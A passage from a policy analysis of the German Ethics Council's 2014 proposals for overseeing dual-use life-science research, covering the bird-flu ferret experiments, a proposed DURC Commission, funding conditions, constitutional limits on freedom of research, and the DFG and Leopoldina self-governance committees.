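3. Funders should attach conditions to money for DURC, and should pay for more research on biosecurity risks.
4. Parliament should define DURC by law, set up the Commission and oblige researchers to consult it.
5. Scientists and the federal government should work towards common rules abroad, including an international agreement.

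Members of the German Ethics Council stressed that the order of the recommendations implied no ranking. Still, beginning with awareness makes practical sense, because the Commission would mostly see projects that researchers had recognised as dangerous themselves. Silja Vöneky, who presented the recommendations to the press, called awareness the starting point. Experience in the Netherlands suggested that a code alone would not create awareness. The Dutch academy of sciences issued a biosecurity code in 2007, and one of its committees later found that doctoral students knew the code less well than experienced scientists did.

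### What the existing rules left out

German laboratories already had many safety rules, but hardly any dealt directly with misuse. Anyone running a genetic engineering laboratory had to appoint a biosafety officer. The Central Committee on Biological Safety assessed the risks of such work, but was not responsible for considering whether others might misuse it. Employers had to assess the hazards of handling germs, but not the risk of misuse. No reporting system covered suspected misuse.

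The German Ethics Council judged the research organisations' own codes insufficient, both individually and together. Under the DFG's code, applicants had to mention possible misuse and review boards had to examine it, but the boards had no criteria for doing so. The Council pointed out that the DFG could in principle still fund experiments like those on bird flu, and even work designed to make an agent more suitable as a weapon.

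The Max Planck Society, an association of 82 research institutes, had stricter rules. Its researchers were, as a last resort, to refrain from irresponsible work, and they could take doubtful cases to an ethics commission. But the rules applied only to people who worked for the Society or used its money. None of the codes covered projects funded by federal ministries, or research at a university that received no DFG money and did not cooperate with the Society.

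The Council therefore wanted one code for everyone, and much of what it proposed to put in it resembles the Max Planck rules. (The DFG and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, were already drafting a code of their own.)

### What would count as DURC

The legal duty to consult the Commission would apply only to DURC, so researchers would need to know exactly what the term covered. The German Ethics Council proposed a statutory definition that largely repeated the one it had taken from the US board, but referred to "essential natural resources" instead of the environment and other legal interests. The government would add an ordinance listing ten kinds of work, and the Commission would keep a list of particularly dangerous agents.

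The ten kinds extend a list of seven that a committee of the US National Research Council proposed in 2004.

| Work intended to | On the US list of 2004? |
|---|---|
| make an agent more harmful | Yes |
| make hosts more susceptible to it | No |
| make it resistant to drugs | Yes |
| make it more transmissible | Yes |
| change its range of hosts | Yes |
| make it more stable | No |
| make it harder to detect | Yes |
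| weaken medical countermeasures | Only for vaccines |
| make it easier to spread or to use as a weapon | Yes |
| create new dangerous agents or recreate eliminated ones | No |

The US government's 2012 policy and the in-house rules of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, already contained versions of the Council's three additions. The last addition is probably the most useful, because it clearly covers the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which fits none of the seven older categories well.

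Vöneky explained that the ten kinds of work would count as DURC only if they involved a listed agent. That can't be quite right for the last kind, since no list can include an agent that nobody has made yet, and the written recommendation doesn't require a listed agent for that kind. The Council deliberately left the choice of agents to the Commission, but compared three existing lists in an appendix, from the German law on weapons of war, a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and US policy. H5 bird-flu viruses are on two of the three.

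A list lets researchers quickly find out whether the law applies to them. But reviewers ignore any agent or activity that isn't on it, an objection people in the Netherlands had raised to the American system. They may also ignore circumstances such as how far a technology has developed. The Dutch academy's committee preferred to have assessors consider the agent, the type of research and the social and political context, without fixed lists. This works only if the assessors know a great deal about all three.

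The Council compromised by using lists for the legal duty and the code for everything else. Under the code, researchers would check whether a project that fell outside the legal definition of DURC still had comparable risks. If so, they should turn to the Commission, according to the German text in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2014), although in the English translation they need only inform it. This check might cover bioregulators, which are biological substances that are neither microorganisms nor toxins. The Council thought they could be relevant to DURC, but none of the existing lists included them.

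The mousepox experiment shows how much this clause might matter. The experiment's danger was unexpected and mousepox is not on any of the three lists, so the project would probably have fallen outside the legal scheme throughout. The team could have used the clause once it saw the result, and the Commission could then have considered adding the virus to its list. But the clause would impose no legal duty, so it would rely on researchers to report a danger that nobody else had noticed, at the risk of delaying their own work.

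### The ferret project before it starts

Suppose a team at a German university had planned the H5N1 ferret experiments under this scheme, with H5N1 on the Commission's list. The team would first have to check whether the project was DURC and record the result. It could ask the university's DURC officer, an adviser on misuse risks, for help. The check would be easy, because the project's purpose was to make a listed virus spread between mammals.

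Most checks would be less obvious, and in most cases researchers would not need to send the project to the Commission. The German Ethics Council based its estimate on ten American projects, which came from a pool of 785 that involved agents covered by the 2012 policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 381 of the 785 and ran the other 404 internally. Seven of the ten were on influenza. If German proportions were similar, researchers would have to check nearly 80 other projects for every one they sent to the Commission.

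All ten American cases were among the funded projects, and none was among the agency's internal ones. This may have an innocent explanation, but we would also expect it if people judged their own work more leniently. The German scheme would have the same weakness, since researchers would make the first classification themselves.

Once the team knew its project was DURC, it would have to consult the Commission before starting. A company would have the same duty. Vöneky told the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk that this was not a disproportionate burden for about ten cases a year, and that an independent commission needed to assess the most dangerous projects. She seems right about the burden of consultation. The checks are a separate burden that would fall on many more people, though each check would usually be short.

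The team would have to answer several questions under the code, and the Commission would go over much the same ground:

- What are the aims and risks of the project?
- Could less risky research achieve the same aims, for example with a weakened virus?
- If something went wrong, would remedies such as drugs or vaccines be available, or is anyone working on them?
- Do the expected benefits justify the risks, or would the project put life, health or the environment in disproportionate danger?

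If the risks are unjustifiable, the team should drop the project and the Commission should vote against it. Some members wanted a stricter test for the most dangerous experiments.

The questions are sensible, but the Council gave the Commission little help in answering the last one. In February 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services had issued more specific criteria for funding experiments that make H5N1 spread between mammals, including whether the virus could arise through natural evolution. This matters for the ferret project because knowing the altered virus's mutations would be much less useful for preparedness if they could never arise in nature. The Commission could consider this point under the Council's questions, but it would have had to think of it without prompting.

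The H5N1 case also suggests why researchers should not answer these questions alone. Fouchier had served on the committee that drafted the Dutch biosecurity code, yet the Council saw no sign that this had affected his decision to do the research or publish it. He may have thought carefully about misuse and concluded that the benefits were greater, but Wilholt's doubts about researchers judging their own field apply even to careful researchers.

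### The vote and the money

The Commission could support the project, recommend changes or vote against it. The majority of the German Ethics Council wanted researchers to have a legal duty to consult the Commission, but no duty to follow its vote.

| What researchers would have to do | Where the duty comes from | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the project is DURC and record the result | Statute | Yes |
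| Consult the Commission before starting | Statute | Yes |
| Keep the Commission informed about the work and its results | Statute | Yes |
| Accept monitoring by a DURC officer | Statute | Yes |
| Report comparable risks outside the definition | Code | No |
| Check again before publication | Code | No |
| Drop the project after a negative vote | Commission's vote | No |
| Follow the Commission's conditions and advice | Commission's vote | Only if a funder makes them terms of the grant |

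A team that received a negative vote could therefore start work immediately without breaking the new law, provided that its laboratory had the usual safety permits. Failing to consult the Commission at all would break the law, but the Council didn't propose a penalty, so Parliament would have had to add one.

The Council wanted funders to enforce the Commission's vote by refusing money for a project after a negative vote, and by writing the Commission's requirements into the funding notice, the document that awards the grant. It also wanted them to fund DURC only if the lead scientist had agreed to comply with the national code. Since life-science projects generally need outside money, this could work well even without a legal ban. It also has a constitutional advantage, because in the Council's view, refusing to fund a project does not in principle restrict the freedom of research, although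 funders must treat applicants equally.

The Council described the funding rule in different ways. In its recommendations, a negative vote rules out funding, while the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pressemitteilung 03 2014* (2014) ties funding to a positive vote. The Council's short summary makes funding contingent on the Commission's "approval". The difference matters if the Commission has not voted yet. The law would require consultation only before the work starts, so a team could win its grant first and consult the Commission afterwards, when it was too late to put conditions into the funding notice. The press release describes the better rule, because a funder that waited for a positive vote would avoid this problem.

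But the funding rule was not among the measures the Council wanted parliament to enact, and Germany had no general law on research funding, so each funder would have to adopt the rule. A federal ministry could do so for its own programmes, but the scientific community runs the DFG and might disagree. The rule also suits project grants better than the general funding that research institutes receive from the state. If an institute paid for an experiment from its general budget, there might be no funding notice in which to write the conditions.

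Privately funded work could more easily go ahead after a negative vote. A pharmaceutical company would have to consult the Commission, but it could still pay for the project itself. The Council addressed its recommendation to private funders as well as public ones, so a charitable foundation might well comply, but a company that had already decided to invest in a project would have less reason to do so.

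Another gap is research with foreign funding, such as the ferret experiments. The NIH paid for Fouchier's project, and the Council reported that no Dutch funding body was involved. If a German team had received American money in the same way, no German funder could have withheld funds after a negative vote. The vote might still have made American officials hesitate or led the university to refuse to host the work, but neither would have had to act on it.

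The Council's international recommendations would only partly close this gap. It wanted the European Union to fund DURC only under comparable conditions, and suggested that the EU consider setting up its own DURC Commission. It also wanted the German government to seek a worldwide definition of DURC, common laboratory safety levels and an agreement on the limits of such research, perhaps beginning with a non-binding declaration by the WHO or UNESCO. Vöneky said members agreed that international or European standards would in principle be the best solution. They may well be, but negotiating them would probably take years. Until then, German reviewers would depend on foreign funders having good rules of their own. The US government began to introduce such rules in 2013, with a policy that also covers American-funded projects abroad.

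The German Ethics Council's account of German liability law suggests that the fear of having to pay damages would not make researchers follow a negative vote. Under the general rules, a laboratory is usually not liable for harm that someone else causes by misusing its work. The Genetic Engineering Act has a stricter rule that does not depend on fault, but it caps liability at 85 million euros and doesn't apply if someone reconstructs an organism from published plans. The researchers would therefore not have had to pay for the harm that people feared most from the ferret papers.

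The code could have some indirect legal force. Employers could make it part of employment contracts, and courts could use it to decide whether a researcher had been negligent. A university that had put the code in its contracts could discipline a researcher who ignored it, even if the researcher had won a grant abroad. Enforcement would again depend on the university, which might be reluctant to act because it values the grant.

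### During the work and before publication

If the Commission voted for the ferret project, the team would have to keep the Commission informed about the work and the results. The DURC officer would monitor the project on site and either check the records or keep them. The German Ethics Council modelled this position on the biosafety officers whom laboratories already had to appoint, and recommended extending their duties to DURC. In many institutions the same person would presumably do both jobs.

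Having biosafety officers monitor the research would be cheap and practical, since they know the laboratories. But they would work for the institutions they monitor, and the Council did not propose giving them the power to stop an experiment. They would mainly be useful for noticing when the risk changes. The danger of the ferret project was partly hypothetical until the virus spread through the air between the animals. At that point the officer and the team could have told the Commission, which could have recommended further precautions or advised against sharing the results with certain partners.

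The Commission would also have advised on publication. Under the code, researchers should in principle publish their results, but consider withholding them in exceptional cases where the opportunities for misuse are too great. Scientists who review papers or edit journals should apply the same principles. The Commission's remit included the "transmission" of findings as well as their publication, so it could have advised the team before a lecture like Fouchier's. Earlier advice would probably have been the scheme's most important addition, though the researchers could have ignored it.

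Existing law was stricter at this stage than the new scheme would have been. Under an EU regulation, exporters need permission to send certain goods and technical information out of the Union, including information on bird-flu viruses. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing in *Science*, an American journal, though he would not have needed one for a Dutch journal. He argued that his work was basic research and therefore exempt, but a Dutch court decided in September 2013 that it had the practical goal of finding out how to make the virus transmissible through the air.

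People can read a paper anywhere, so it is hard to see why its danger should depend on which country the journal is in. The European Society for Virology objected that a department of the Dutch trade ministry should not decide where scientists may publish. A DURC Commission would have been much better qualified to judge the paper but, unlike the trade officials, would not have had the power to forbid publication.

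### Members, whistleblowers and reports

The Council left many details of the Commission to parliament, including its size, how to select its members and how they would reach decisions. The Council reported that members of the Bundestag, whom it met on the day it published the opinion, asked mainly about who should sit on the Commission and what its recommendations would mean for funding. The Dutch academy's committee had been more precise about a similar body and wanted five to seven core members, who would call in specialists when needed.

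The German Ethics Council specified that the DURC Commission should be interdisciplinary, with experts in the life sciences and security, as well as "biosecurity expertise from civil society". It did not ask for ethicists, lawyers or lay people. This is odd, because the Commission's hardest question was whether a benefit justified a risk, and the Council itself had argued that experts should not be the only people to judge such questions. Someone from a campaigning group might bring a wider view, but would still have to be an expert in biosecurity. Parliament could have added other members, and probably should have.

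The Commission would be attached to an existing institution, such as the Robert Koch Institute, and would work closely with the Central Committee on Biological Safety. The Robert Koch Institute was a sensible choice because it had expertise in the subject and already had binding in-house rules on dual use. But those rules covered the institute's own research, so the Commission might one day have to vote on one of its host's projects, and would need enough independence to vote against it.

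Besides voting on projects, the Commission would advise individual researchers and evaluate DURC projects after they ended. It would also exchange information with similar bodies abroad and report regularly on new developments in the life sciences. Early advice is useful because a team can change a plan more easily before it has invested much in it. But it could also make the Commission less impartial, since members who helped design a project might find it awkward to vote against it later.

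The Commission would also receive and record whistleblowers' reports of worrying events, and investigate where necessary. These reports might be its only way to learn of a project that a team had wrongly classified as harmless or had never checked. The recommendation did not mention protection for whistleblowers. The Leibniz Association, another group of German research institutes, had promised in its 2012 code that nobody would be disadvantaged for reporting suspected misuse. The national code would have needed a similar promise, because a doctoral student is unlikely to report a supervisor without one.

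The Commission would publish an annual report on its work. Every four years the federal government would use these reports and a separate evaluation to tell the Bundestag whether the procedure had proved effective and whether Germany needed an approval procedure after all. The majority was thus willing to try the milder system first and tighten it if necessary.

On the Council's own estimate, the Commission would have voted on fewer than 40 projects by the first report. The evaluators could count how many teams had consulted it late or ignored its advice, and a few ignored negative votes would be a strong argument for a duty to obtain approval. They could learn little from an absence of attacks. They would also need to look for DURC projects that had never reached the Commission. The duty to record every check would let them take a sample of the projects that researchers had classified as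 harmless and have other experts classify them again.

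## Limits on freedom of research, and where the members disagreed

In Germany the state has to justify any restriction on research, even a duty to consult a commission. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, protects the freedom of science and lists no grounds on which the state may limit it. The Federal Constitutional Court applies the article to any "serious, planned attempt to establish truth", inside or outside universities. The German Ethics Council interpreted the article as covering industrial research as well, though some lawyers dispute this.

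Some lawyers would protect freedom of research only when it is used responsibly. The Council thought that this condition contradicted the purpose of the article, which is to let science develop openly and on its own terms. If irresponsible research had no protection, the state could forbid the ferret experiments by calling them irresponsible. On the Council's reading, researchers keep their right even when their work may harm others, and the state has to show that other interests outweigh that right.

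In *Ethikrat*, an interview from August 2014, Vöneky called this level of protection an exception in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights covers science only implicitly, as part of freedom of expression, which states may restrict for reasons such as national security or health. But she added that even in Germany, the constitution makes only human dignity untouchable. The state can restrict freedom of research if the reasons are weighty enough and the restriction is proportionate.

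### Weighing research against lives

Because Article 5(3) sets no express limit on freedom of research, the state can restrict research only to protect something else that the constitution protects, not merely because voters dislike it. Article 2(2) protects life and physical integrity, which the German Ethics Council took to include the health of the whole population. Article 20a protects animals and the natural foundations of life, and mentions the state's responsibility towards future generations. The Council also cited Article 26(1), on securing peace.

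These articles also oblige the state to provide at least a minimum of effective protection. Parliament has wide discretion over the means, which could be a professional code, a duty to notify, a permit requirement or a ban. Whatever it chooses protects some people by intruding on the rights of others, and it must count that intrusion against the measure.

Parliament then has to weigh the possible harm against the severity of the restriction and the possible benefits of the research. It has to consider how likely and how large the harm is, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a milder measure would control it. The state has to act if there are grounds to expect that somebody will use a biological weapon, but rules about procedure and organisation may be enough if there is only a general possibility of misuse. The Council's preference for a commission fits this second case well.

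The duty to protect life can count both for and against a ban on research into dangerous germs, since a ban might also prevent the development of a vaccine. The likelihood of an attack, one of the main factors to weigh, is unknown.

The opinion gives two answers on whether the danger is definite enough to justify restrictions. On one view, misuse is unlikely and its scale uncertain, and such an abstract danger can justify far-reaching restrictions only to a very limited extent, if at all. On the other, the threat of bioterrorism is real and therefore concrete enough. This second argument is incomplete, because terrorists may well be looking for biological weapons even if there is no reason to think that a particular flu experiment would help them. The two views are easier to reconcile if stricter restrictions require stronger evidence. A plausible worry could then justify a conversation with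 a commission, but not a ban.

### What parliament has to settle itself

The Constitutional Court requires parliament, rather than officials, to take the essential decisions in matters that affect fundamental rights or society as a whole, and to settle how detailed the rules must be. When knowledge changes quickly, parliament may be unable to write an exact rule. According to the German Ethics Council, it must then at least lay down a procedure by law, including how officials obtain outside expertise, and make sure that the deciding bodies are balanced and competent. The DURC Commission more or less fits this description.

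Vöneky used the same principle against leaving everything to scientists. Because the freedom of research is so important, she argued, researchers cannot be the only people who define its limits, and parliament has to give those limits democratic legitimacy. A code that most scientists support also constrains colleagues who disagree with it, and the people who might die in an epidemic have no vote in a scientific society.

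The principle is also awkward for the Council's own scheme. Parliament would decide who sits on the Commission and what it considers, but the Commission would decide how much danger is too much, which is arguably the most essential question. The Council acknowledged that lawyers disagree about how precise a statute has to be when new knowledge keeps appearing.

### Laws written with accidents in mind

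Suppose a German team wants to make H7N9, the other bird-flu virus for which researchers proposed such work, spread through the air between ferrets. It already needs permission under the Infection Protection Act to handle the virus, and this depends on the team's expertise and reliability. The Genetic Engineering Act also requires approval for work in the two highest of four safety classes, and the authority must obtain an opinion from the Central Committee on Biological Safety. Some laboratories must have their staff screened. Ordinances determine which ones, but the German Ethics Council thought these ordinances too inflexible to catch a single experiment that unexpectedly turned out to be dangerous.

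Officials could therefore examine the building, the equipment and the staff, and approve the project without anyone having considered what a stranger might do with the published results. They would also find it hard to use their existing powers against such misuse, because the Infection Protection Act allows them to intervene only against a concrete danger. A small probability can be enough if the possible damage is very grave, but the mere possibility that terrorists might misuse the work is not. Similarly, under EU export controls, officials cannot refuse a licence just because people could in principle misuse the goods.

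International law does not fill the gap either. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids developing biological agents for hostile purposes but allows research for protective and other peaceful purposes. It does not define which kinds or quantities of agent a peaceful purpose justifies, and a team preparing for a pandemic could easily claim such a purpose. The treaty also has no system for checking compliance. Sylvia Groneick of the German Foreign Office writes in the law journal Ordnung der Wissenschaft (2015) that an attempt to create one failed in 2001, partly because it was difficult to tell military from civilian research.

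The rules for preventing accidents also make theft harder, but they do little to prevent misuse of the information in a paper. The Council found no coherent set of German, European or international rules that dealt directly with the misuse of research.

### Why there is no list of forbidden experiments

Parliament could have closed the gap by banning certain experiments. Vöneky said the Council had discussed banning work such as making flu viruses more dangerous. Its main objection was that a ban must be precise enough for researchers to know what the law requires, but a precise ban covers only the experiments people can already imagine. She wanted rules that would not be out of date in six months, so the Council chose a procedure in which a commission assesses each project by criteria set in law.

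The Council's scheme still uses a list, since ten kinds of work would trigger the duty to consult. But if that list included a harmless project by accident, the team would only lose some time talking to the Commission, whereas a ban with the same mistake would stop the project. Parliament can therefore describe the work more broadly when the consequence is only a consultation.

Vöneky also called bans the most intrusive kind of regulation. People can evade them, but no researcher wants to commit a crime, and funders stop supporting a field once parts of it are illegal. These effects make bans intrusive, but they also suggest that bans work. She was more sceptical about bans on publication, because by that stage the knowledge exists and can spread by other routes. She would accept such a ban only in exceptional cases, for example if an experiment turned out to have an especially high potential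 for misuse.

Her point about precision is convincing against a list of named experiments. It is weaker against the kind of rule some Council members wanted, which would describe a result, such as a virus that could cause an epidemic, without specifying how scientists might produce it. Such a rule would stay useful for longer, but researchers would find it harder to know in advance whether it applied to them.

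### A presumption against the most dangerous projects

The members agreed that projects capable of producing an epidemic pathogen needed special attention, but disagreed about how the Commission should treat them. Some favoured a presumption of inadmissibility, under which the Commission would vote against such a project unless it would probably bring a "direct, concrete and preponderant benefit" in protecting human life and health. Others wanted the Commission to judge every DURC project on its merits and oppose it only if the risks were indefensible compared with the possible benefits. The German Ethics Council's recommendations include the presumption as an addition to both the code and the Commission's instructions, but attribute it only to "some members".

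The two rules often lead to the same vote. In each of the following cases, the H7N9 team has shown that no safer experiment would answer its question.

| What the Commission finds | Judged on its merits | Under the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| An outbreak has begun, and doctors need the result to choose between two vaccines | For | For |
| The result may improve monitoring of the virus some years from now | For, unless the risk is disproportionate | Against |
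| The result would add almost nothing to existing knowledge | Against | Against |

The rules differ when the benefit is plausible but distant, as it is in much basic research and probably was in the original ferret experiments. For such work, the presumption would come close to a ban with an exception for emergencies. It would also require the Commission to reject a project when it could not make up its mind, whereas a Commission judging on the merits would let the project go ahead unless it could show the risk to be indefensible.

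Members who opposed the presumption pointed to the freedom of science and its value to society. They also saw little reason to single out some DURC projects, because there were so few and all of them involved agents that could be used as weapons of mass destruction. They could have strengthened their case by adding that the Commission could already oppose the worst projects. The presumption would therefore change the result only where reviewers had studied a project carefully and thought it justified, or at least not unjustified.

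The best answer is that reviewers may tend to be too generous, because they would hear about the benefits from enthusiastic applicants and have nobody to tell them what an attacker was planning. If so, a stricter rule would correct for it, and this would matter most where a single mistake could start an epidemic. Supporters of the presumption argued instead that a general legal rule served democracy, the rule of law and the state's duty to protect life better than a series of individual decisions. This fits the principle that parliament should take essential decisions itself, because under such a rule parliament would at least have said what it considered too dangerous.

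But the presumption has a threshold problem of its own. A virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, and nobody could ethically test whether it does. In the English translation, the discussion of the presumption covers viruses with "the potential to cause a serious epidemic", while the recommendations require that an epidemic be "likely". The H7N9 virus would surely have the potential, but the team could plausibly deny that an epidemic was likely. The Commission would then have to decide how dangerous the virus was before it knew which rule to apply. (The recommendations also speak of strengthening virulence, which might seem to leave out contagiousness. Elsewhere, however, the Council counts greater transmissibility as one way of making a microbe more harmful.)

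### Approval or consultation

Members also disagreed about whether a vote by the Commission should be enough. Some members wanted researchers to get approval from a federal authority, such as the Robert Koch Institute, after consulting the Commission. They suggested following the Genetic Engineering Act and involving the Central Committee on Biological Safety. The Council also mentioned that the Commission itself could be the approving authority.

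Requiring approval would close the gaps in the funding rule, because a refusal would also stop companies and teams with foreign grants. The authority could tailor its decision to the project, for example by requiring outside monitoring or restricting publication, and refuse approval only as a last resort. Researchers might also benefit, because they could challenge the authority's decision in court, whereas a negative vote might lose them a grant without giving them a formal decision to challenge. German research already requires approval in some cases. The H7N9 team needs it because the virus could escape by accident, so it would be odd to require only advice about the risk that somebody copies the virus.

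Consultation was modelled on medical research on people, in which doctors have a professional duty to get advice from an ethics commission before they start. The best argument for consultation is that the state should try a milder measure before a harsher one, particularly when it cannot show how large the danger is. The Council warned that bureaucracy might hinder legitimate research, and early advice is probably more useful if a team can speak openly without fearing an immediate refusal. The majority also allowed for the possibility of requiring approval later, through the government's review every four years.

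Even Vöneky, who led the drafting, did not always distinguish the two models. She said in her interview that the Commission could forbid individual projects if their risks predominated, but under the majority's recommendation it could only vote against them.

The two disagreements affect each other. Suppose the H7N9 project falls into the middle row of the table, with a distant benefit and a risk that is not disproportionate, and a company is paying for it. Without the presumption, the project could proceed whether researchers had to consult the Commission or get its approval. With the presumption, the Commission would vote against the project, but the company could start anyway if researchers only had to consult. Only the presumption and an approval requirement together would stop it, so a member who cared most about preventing an epidemic virus would have needed to win both arguments.

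The Council still agreed on a common procedure, because supporters of the presumption needed someone to judge the exceptions and its opponents needed someone to weigh each project. All members could support a legal definition of DURC, a duty to consult and a record of what happened. This suggests that people can set up a body to examine dangerous research without first agreeing on how much danger is acceptable, which is encouraging for anyone who wants such a body in another field.

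The drawback is that the disagreement moves to the Commission. Two commissions with the same statute and the same facts could vote differently on the middle case, depending on their members. Parliament would then influence the threshold mainly by choosing those members, which is less open than writing a rule. To its credit, the Council printed both versions instead of hiding the difference in vague wording, so the Bundestag could have chosen one.

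### The objection from constitutional law

A professor of public law at Hamburg argued at length in the same issue of Ordnung der Wissenschaft that the Council's approach endangered freedom of research. The articles in the issue came from talks at a symposium in Freiburg in July 2014. Vöneky's chair helped organise the symposium, and Vöneky co-signed the introduction. The replies below come from the Council's opinion, Vöneky's interview and another article in the issue. The opinion and the interview appeared before the professor's article, so they do not respond to it directly.

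He objected mainly to an idea of security without limits. The less people know about a threat, he argued, the more damage they tend to describe, as if a big enough catastrophe could make up for the missing evidence. Researchers who can offer only a possible medical benefit some years away then struggle to defend their work against a story about millions of deaths. He accepted that protecting life can justify restrictions, even before there is a danger in the strict legal sense, but he wanted factual grounds for them, not just an imaginable chain of events from an experiment to an attack.

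Vöneky took the opposite view of uncertainty. She said that even if nobody knows how large the risk of misuse is, the state has to do everything justifiable to reduce it, especially where the damage could be catastrophic. Gunnar Jeremias, writing on arms control in Ordnung der Wissenschaft, offers some support to both sides. He saw no acute threat from biological weapons and thought that reports about a laptop captured from Islamic State were exaggerated. But he described the Biological Weapons Convention as a preventive treaty, with the advantage that it doesn't have to deal with existing arsenals. Prevention has to start before there is an identifiable attacker. Still, the Hamburg professor was right that "justifiable" needs a more definite meaning, because otherwise the state could restrict almost any work with a dangerous germ.

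He also objected to asking whether the benefits of research justify its risks. Article 5(3) protects research whether or not it is useful, and the Constitutional Court has held that science serves society best when it does not have to consider usefulness. In his view, the state should weigh the freedom itself against other people's rights, and count benefits only where the research protects something like life or health. The German Ethics Council had partly addressed this objection by including the chance of gaining new knowledge among the factors to consider. The two approaches would probably differ little for a virus that might cause an epidemic, since curiosity alone would hardly justify the risk under either. For less dangerous work, his approach would protect researchers who cannot say how their results will be useful.

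He considered the presumption of inadmissibility hardly compatible with the constitution. He objected that a mere possibility of misuse would count against the researcher, while the benefit would have to be direct, concrete and probable. He also complained that the presumption ignored laboratory safety measures, which he thought should normally come before any ban. Such measures help prevent accidents but do much less against misuse, since a better laboratory does not stop anyone from reading the paper. His objection to the unequal standards is harder to dismiss. Unequal standards can be reasonable when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, and regulators do not wait for proof that a new drug is harmful before they restrict it. But a pandemic that research could have prevented may be just as bad as an attack, so supporters of the presumption would have to show why wrongly allowing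 research is worse than wrongly forbidding it.

His argument about publication relied on the constitution's ban on censorship. The Council had reported a view that the ban covers only the freedoms in Article 5(1), such as freedom of the press, and so does not prevent restrictions on scientific papers. He found it strange that science, which the constitution protects without reservation, should have less protection from censorship than newspapers. If he was right, the state could not require researchers to get the Commission's agreement before publishing, though they could still ask for its advice.

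His argument about money may be the strongest objection to the majority's scheme. The Council had assumed that refusing to fund a project does not in principle restrict the freedom of research. He replied that governments have cut universities' basic budgets to make them compete for outside money, so a refusal can have much the same effect as a ban and may need a similar justification. A state with good evidence of danger could still justify a refusal. But if he is right, the majority's scheme is more restrictive than it looked, and the case for a formal approval procedure is stronger, because researchers could at least challenge its decisions in court.

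He did not object to better training or appeals to scientists' own responsibility, and he thought the law could require researchers to reflect on the consequences of their work. He would even accept a commission that assessed the dangers of an experiment itself. He objected most strongly to the state restricting knowledge because of what unknown third parties might do with it, which was the danger the Council had designed the Commission to address.

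## Self-governance by the research organisations

The research organisations relied on training, advice and researchers' own judgement, which even the Hamburg professor could mostly accept. The DFG and the Leopoldina dated their recommendations 28 May 2014, three weeks after the Ethics Council presented its opinion, and published them in June. According to the DFG's *Development of the Topic*, its commission on genetic research had already issued a code for work with dangerous microorganisms in 2008 and updated it in 2013.

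According to a footnote in DFG and Leopoldina's *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (2014), the new text came from the Max Planck Society's rules of March 2010. The Council's proposed code also resembled those rules, so the research organisations and the Council largely agreed about what researchers should consider before starting a dangerous project. They disagreed about whether the law should require researchers to consult anyone, and whether the advice should come from one national commission or from a committee at each institution.

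Lengauer (2022) lists ten recommendations in *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung in Deutschland*. Researchers should follow ethical principles that go beyond the law, analyse and reduce the risks of their work, document and report those risks, and consider the dangers of publishing. Institutions should train their staff, define ethical rules and set up advisory committees. In the 2022 revision, the DFG and the Leopoldina also list abandoning the research as a last resort.

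The recommendations cover all sciences. Research is "security-relevant" if people could misuse the results to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence, and it is "of concern" if they could do so directly and the damage would be significant. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) gives the example of a study of how young people become radicalised online. The study found that videos of beheadings were popular but did little to radicalise viewers, and that the magazines of Islamic State and al-Qaeda had the greatest effect on the few people who read them. These findings are useful to both deradicalisation programmes and recruiters. The Council's scheme was limited to the life sciences, so it would not have covered this study. The broader definition also includes a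 lot of work that could never cause a catastrophe, which makes the statistics below harder to interpret.

The DFG and the Leopoldina created the Joint Committee to put the recommendations into practice, and it first met on 13 February 2015, according to the DFG's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research*. It was supposed to last three years, but the two organisations have repeatedly extended its mandate, which now runs to 31 March 2030. It normally has 12 members from different disciplines. In 2024 they included a virologist, a lawyer, a medical ethicist and the president of the Robert Koch Institute.

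The Joint Committee encourages institutions to set up local ethics committees (KEFs in German), gives them model statutes and lists of questions, brings their members together and surveys their work. It does not vote on projects, and responsibility for each case stays with the institution where the research takes place. If a local committee cannot adequately assess a project, the Leopoldina may appoint a temporary group of experts to weigh the risks and benefits.

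### An energy project at Jülich

At a meeting of local committees in September 2024, Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs described a case from Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large research centre where some researchers planned an energy project with a foreign military partner. Jülich requires its staff to consult the local committee about security-relevant projects, and the department that handles outside funding helps make sure they do. This is sensible because the department sees contracts anyway and does not depend on the researchers to notice a problem.

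Other institutions leave more to the researchers. Under the model statutes that the Joint Committee published in 2016, researchers "should" seek advice before starting a project with significant security-relevant risks. Funders add some pressure. The DFG asks applicants to check their projects and, if they see a direct risk of misuse, to explain why the benefits justify it. They must attach a statement from their local committee only if their university's rules required them to involve it. Some of the federal research ministry's calls for proposals require applicants to involve their institution's committee if it has one. Oddly, these two committee requirements make more work for applicants whose institution has stricter rules or a committee.

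Who hears the case also depends on the institution. About a third have a single commissioner instead of a committee, who usually looks into cases on request and asks others for expertise. Most institutions have a body that deals mainly with security-relevant research, but more than a third use an ethics committee that already had other duties, such as reviewing studies on people. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, writes that medical ethics committees in Germany have at least six members, usually including someone qualified as a judge, an expert in medical ethics and three people with a background in clinical medicine. Such a committee may have nobody who knows much about viruses or weapons. The University of Mannheim deals with this by adding two members with relevant expertise when its ethics committee hears a security case.

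The Jülich committee pays particular attention to the aims of the researchers and their partners, and to how close a technology is to practical use. The centre's peace clause commits it to peaceful research. The committee voted against one project because the partners had not settled how they would publish the results and because it could not rule out that someone would develop and use the product mainly for military purposes.

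A local committee can approve a project, approve it with conditions, or advise against part or all of it. Its vote is advice to the institution or the researcher and is not legally binding. At Jülich the executive board makes the final decision after the vote, so researchers who disagree with the committee would have to persuade the board. Elsewhere they may be able to proceed without persuading anyone. The presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina write in their preface to the 2024 report that researchers remain responsible for deciding for or against a project.

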